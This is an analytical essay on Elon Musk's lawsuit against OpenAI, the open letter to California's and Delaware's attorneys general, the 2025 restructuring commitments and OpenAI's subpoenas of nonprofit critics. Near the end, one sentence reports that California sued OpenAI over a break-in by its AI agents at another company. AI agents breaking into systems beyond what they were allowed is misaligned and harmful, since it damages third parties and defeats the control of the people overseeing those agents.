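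Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jurors came in, telling the judge, "This is a real risk, we all could die." She answered that it was ironic that his client, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact space", as quoted in TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* (2026). She added that some people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. "There are risks, sure," she said, and she thought a federal court might one day hold a trial about them, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), but this trial was about a charitable trust.

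Russell testified the following Monday, for $5,000 an hour. He told the jurors about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis. He also said that whichever company built AGI first would have "a very big advantage", and that this winner-take-all contest was a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* judged that he had explained the danger of such a race without showing that OpenAI broke a specific commitment. That seems fair, and the missing fourth opinion would not have changed it. Russell could explain why the founders might have wanted a nonprofit in charge, but he did not know what they had promised Musk.

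### Motive and money

Musk's defenders could reply that a plaintiff's motive does not decide whether his claim is true. Some of the best evidence in the case came from people with no wish to help him. In a March 2018 email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

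This reply only partly answers the doubt. Musk had no written agreement, so his claim that he attached conditions to his gifts rested partly on his own testimony. Jurors who thought he was suing to damage a rival had a reason to discount that testimony.

Musk's other reply was to redirect any money from the case to the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) reported that in January he had asked for $79 billion to $134 billion for himself. His expert, Wazzan, credited Musk's contributions with 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value and, according to OpenAI, agreed in a deposition that some of the nonprofit's economic interests "would transfer to Musk". On 13 March, Musk's lawyer confirmed to the judge that the remedy was the same for every claim. Less than four weeks later, Musk promised not to seek a remedy "directed to benefiting himself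 personally".

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) observed that jurors would probably know that Musk was the richest man in the world, and would prefer the amended remedies to ones that made him richer. The timing suggests the change was tactical. But his court filing gave up a claim to a huge sum, which largely answers the charge that he was suing for a payout.

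It does much less to reduce his conflict of interest. He still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring, and either step would have disrupted OpenAI, a competitor of his company xAI, no matter who got the money.

### Sincerity, the right to sue and safety

Commentators often conflated whether Musk was sincere, whether he had a legal right to sue, and whether his winning would have made AI safer, though a person could reasonably answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Axios, for instance, wrote during his testimony that the outcome could depend on the debate over his motives.

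The best evidence that Musk was sincere is his public statement in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He had not yet founded xAI, so he had no rival AI company to promote. The remark also hurts his case, because it suggests that he knew enough to sue before the August 2021 cut-off. The Tesla proposal and xAI are evidence against his sincerity. He may well have believed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission and also wanted to beat it, and the evidence is consistent with both.

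Musk's right to sue did not depend on his motives. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes Wiblin, who called the right to sue "a slightly boring technical legal question" and separated it from whether OpenAI was doing something wrong. Only the attorney general could enforce charitable trusts in California until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed other people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue, partly because relying on one official was impractical. A later court allowed a donor who had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery to sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of the gift. The judge relied on both cases in January, and neither was decided on the plaintiff's motives. If anything, Musk put his legal position at risk in April by making his request more selfless, because OpenAI argued that he could sue over his own loss but not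 on the nonprofit's behalf.

The hardest of these questions is whether a win would have made AI safer. Musk wanted an order holding OpenAI to "safety-first AI development", backed by the court's power to punish violations. OpenAI objected that a judge would have to police its product releases and fundraising indefinitely. The judge had also kept most of the argument about AI risk out of the trial, and so would have had little evidence to work from.

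Other companies would have kept building AI in the meantime. If Russell is right about the advantage of reaching AGI first, slowing OpenAI down would have helped whichever rival was next, and Musk's company xAI was one of those rivals. *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, that AI was uncontrollable, and in the same talk urged SpaceX to catch up with its competitors. Marcus reasonably hoped that a win would force OpenAI to benefit humanity, but no remedy Musk asked for would have limited xAI.

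## The open letter and the appeal to the attorneys general

Critics who shared Musk's complaint but not his interests could turn to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike Musk, neither official owned a competing AI company, and both had a much clearer right to act than a donor did. They could also negotiate with OpenAI before a restructuring closed and monitor the company afterward. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

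### Who may sue over charitable assets

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. As set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, they are:

- the charitable corporation, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer of the corporation;
- a director of the corporation;
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a reversionary one (a right to get them back);
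- the attorney general, or someone to whom the attorney general grants relator status.

A relator is a private person who sues on the attorney general's behalf and under their supervision. Musk had left the board in 2018, so his realistic options were the last two. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that officials rarely grant relator status, and that in California she had mostly seen it in disputes over who may hold public office.

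The same section also bars a court from canceling a contract if one of the parties gave up something of value in good faith, without knowing that a trust restricted the assets. This protects some investors and is a good reason to challenge a deal before it closes.

Chan Loui said that if the attorneys general did nothing, the judge could instead appoint a "special interest party", such as a foundation that cares about safe AI, to argue for the public. The judge would consider whether the attorney general was failing to act, perhaps for lack of money or staff, whether the assets would otherwise go unprotected, how serious the alleged misconduct was, and whether the remedy would serve the charity's purposes. Musk could have stayed in the case while that party represented the public.

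Courts seldom do this, and the judge never did it in this case. It also became harder to justify once both attorneys general were openly reviewing OpenAI's plans.

### The Not For Private Gain letter

Not for Private Gain, an open letter published on 23 April 2025, urged attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware to stop the 2024 plan. More than 30 people and organizations signed it, including three Nobel laureates (Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz), law professors such as Lessig and Dorff, and ten former OpenAI employees.

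Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk", NBC DFW reported. The group later said that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from one, according to Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* in Obsolete.

Still, some people were involved in both efforts. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that five signatories had joined the former employees' amicus brief less than two weeks earlier. Two more worked for Encode, which had supported part of Musk's injunction request, and Russell later testified as Musk's expert. Hinton was right that the letter was independent of the lawsuit, but the overlap made it easier for OpenAI to treat its critics as one campaign.

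The signatories argued that building AGI is only one way for OpenAI to pursue its mission, not the mission itself. They cited a 1991 Delaware ruling to argue that a charity's directors exceed their powers by doing something that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals. They said giving up control of OpenAI was such a threat and, like Encode, thought no price could make up for it. They compared it to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

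The signatories also warned the attorneys general that the plan would weaken their oversight of OpenAI. An attorney general can enforce a charity director's duty to the public. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and most of them would want more profit.

Like Chan Loui, the signatories were not convinced that the public would be better off if OpenAI won the race to AGI. They pointed to reports of rushed safety testing and to OpenAI's broken promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team. They added that if the worry was that a Chinese company would build AGI first, OpenAI could help another American company. They claimed that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard, not that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

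The letter listed six safeguards, most of which Altman had described to Congress in May 2023, and what the signatories expected to happen to each:

- **Profit comes second to the charitable purpose:** the plan would end this.
- **OpenAI's leaders have a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce:** the plan would end this too.
- **Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest:** press reports suggested that the cap would go.
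- **Most board members are independent:** OpenAI had not said whether this would continue.
- **AGI belongs to the nonprofit:** by default it would belong to the new company.
- **OpenAI's charter promises help to a safety-conscious rival that is ahead:** OpenAI had not said whether the new company would keep this promise.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, including what had changed since Altman praised these safeguards to Congress. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in control, but they didn't think that was enough, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. So they asked for a board with its own staff and budget, AI expertise, and a majority with no financial interest in the business. They also wanted any director removed who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the plan. These requests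 at least addressed the weakness that Altman's 2023 firing had exposed.

Other groups had already written to the attorneys general. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked Bonta twice in 2024 to investigate, and its second letter used Musk's allegations as evidence, according to *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Meta, an OpenAI competitor, objected in December 2024. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned Bonta. The coalition focused on getting the nonprofit a fair price for its assets, whereas the Not For Private Gain signatories thought the nonprofit shouldn't sell control at all.

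### What the attorneys general did

Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports about OpenAI's intentions. She told the court about it in an amicus brief that took neither side, as covered in Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) reports that Musk's side welcomed her interest but called it late, and said she could not protect the plaintiffs' interests.

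On 14 April 2025, Bonta's office refused Musk's request for relator status. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk seemed to want the charitable assets "for his own use" and that a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought", as quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's $97.4 billion bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Noble declined to reconsider in June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

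OpenAI gave the judge a copy of the refusal the day after receiving it. But Noble objected to Musk acting for the state and did not clear OpenAI. Bonta's own investigation continued.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had signed the April letter and runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, was not reassured. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, recorded eight days later, he said that the nonprofit then managed the business directly and could itself stop the release of an unsafe model. In a public benefit corporation, he said, it might only get to choose the directors, who could not put the mission first even if they wanted to. SoftBank, the investor with the most at stake, seemed to agree the change was small. Its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reported.

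Whitmer's group proposed writing the mission's priority over profit into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general obtained a narrower version of this in October, along with about twenty other commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main ones:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares.
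- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- The company gives the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.
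- Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee are available twice a year.
- The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

These terms have some gaps. The nonprofit's board may give up its special shares, and the nonprofit would then lose most of its power. It also shares the power to remove directors with the other investors, two-thirds of whom can remove one. Delaware's terms were similar, and Jennings hired an investment bank to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

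Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). It's hard to call the deal hasty when Delaware had spent more than a year on it. But he was right that it didn't settle Musk's case, because one of its clauses says it doesn't affect the parties' rights in other litigation.

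### Whitmer's view of the deal

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates still had concerns. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (November 2025), Whitmer said he had "no doubt" that the deal was better than the 2024 plan. He also saw a reasonable case that it improved on the situation before that plan, because the attorneys general were now paying attention and had specific terms to enforce. But he called it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

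The deal kept some of the six safeguards in the April letter and weakened or removed others. It kept a majority of independent directors and put the mission ahead of profit, but only on safety and security. It replaced the profit caps with a 26 percent stake for the nonprofit and a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. Whitmer most regretted the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights to the technology, which would once have ended when OpenAI achieved AGI, run until 2032.

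In its charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that is ahead, and 80,000 Hours described that promise as still binding. But California's memorandum only requires the company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use". It is unclear whether anyone could force OpenAI to stop competing on that basis.

Whitmer's biggest practical worry was the Safety and Security Committee. Its four members were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and they would have to stand up to investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Three of the four also sat on the company's board. He thought they were a good group on the whole, but wanted them to hire their own staff.

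Wiblin suggested that giving up exclusive control of AGI might be worth it to stay competitive, if the committee does its job. Whitmer called this "not crazy" but said OpenAI hadn't seemed to have much trouble raising money under the old structure. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta that many potential investors declined to invest because of that structure. Obsolete said this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of OpenAI's October 2024 round than was on offer. Both can be true, since a round can fill up even when some investors stay away. But if this one did, the old structure was less of an obstacle than OpenAI claimed.

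If OpenAI breaks the commitments, either attorney general can take it to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by its AI agents at another company, but it is unconfirmed whether that suit relies on the 2025 commitments.

### How OpenAI tied its critics to Musk

OpenAI's lawyers answered the California coalition's petition on 15 May 2025 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI to advance their own commercial interests", and that the coalition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, complained to Obsolete that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

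The lawyers' more serious argument was that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the business, which it had received at fair value in 2019 and had never diverted to private use. They pointed out that the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation also controls a company, the maker of the Firefox browser. They faulted the petition for claiming that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control, but that was OpenAI's announced plan when the coalition wrote the petition.

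Later that year, OpenAI used the Musk case to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The blogger thezvi reproduced accounts from two recipients, along with OpenAI's replies, in *OpenAI #15*.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena for, among other things, his private communications about SB 53. Encode, which had three full-time employees, supported the bill, a California AI transparency measure that the legislature was still debating. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. He objected to the demand and said OpenAI never replied. He called the episode the most stressful period of his career.

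Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticized the restructuring. OpenAI demanded every document he had about its governance and investors. He wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered, "man I wish". According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, insurers then refused to cover his group, and at least one did so because of the dispute between Musk and OpenAI.

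Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group enters a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the Midas Project had also backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He described requests for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers expect to narrow later.

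Kwon had a point about Encode, because a company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is paying for a supporting brief. But the requests he published to defend himself went much further. OpenAI had asked for everything Encode had on SB 53, whether or not it involved Musk, and for the names of all Encode's funders. Kwon's explanation is weaker still for the Midas Project, which had not filed anything in the case. Neither his replies nor the May letter contained evidence that Musk had funded or directed either group.

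In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate Musk. This complaint targeted Musk rather than people who agreed with him. Kwon accused him of "improper and anti-competitive behavior" and of repeatedly trying to take over the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

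### Which pressure changed OpenAI's plans

The evidence is strongest for the attorneys general's influence on OpenAI's decision. The Delaware Department of Justice said OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI's lawyers likewise wrote that the board decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. Neither account is neutral, since officials like to claim credit and OpenAI would not want to give Musk any. But the officials did have leverage, because OpenAI needed their approval and stood to lose as much as $10 billion of its latest funding if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

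The April letter came out 12 days before OpenAI reversed itself. Delaware's review was already six months old by then, so the letter can't have started the process. Whitmer thought that public advocacy had given the attorneys general "the courage of their convictions". He had an interest in believing this, but the final terms give him some support. In May, OpenAI's lawyers still said directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests. By October, the company had to put the mission first on safety and security, and this requirement appeared in the document that Whitmer's group had suggested. The officials might have come up with it themselves, but the critics had publicly asked for it five months earlier.

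Musk's suit had fewer visible results. It gave Public Citizen material for its second letter, and the judge's offer of an early trial must have worried OpenAI and its investors. Bonta said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to TipRanks' *California AG says will not oppose OpenAI's recapitalization plan*. The investigation therefore began around the spring of 2024, soon after Musk first sued, though Public Citizen had already asked Bonta to look into OpenAI by then. The suit probably added to the pressure, but it could not have stopped the 2024 plan by itself, because Musk failed to get an injunction and his trial began six months after the 2025 restructuring closed.
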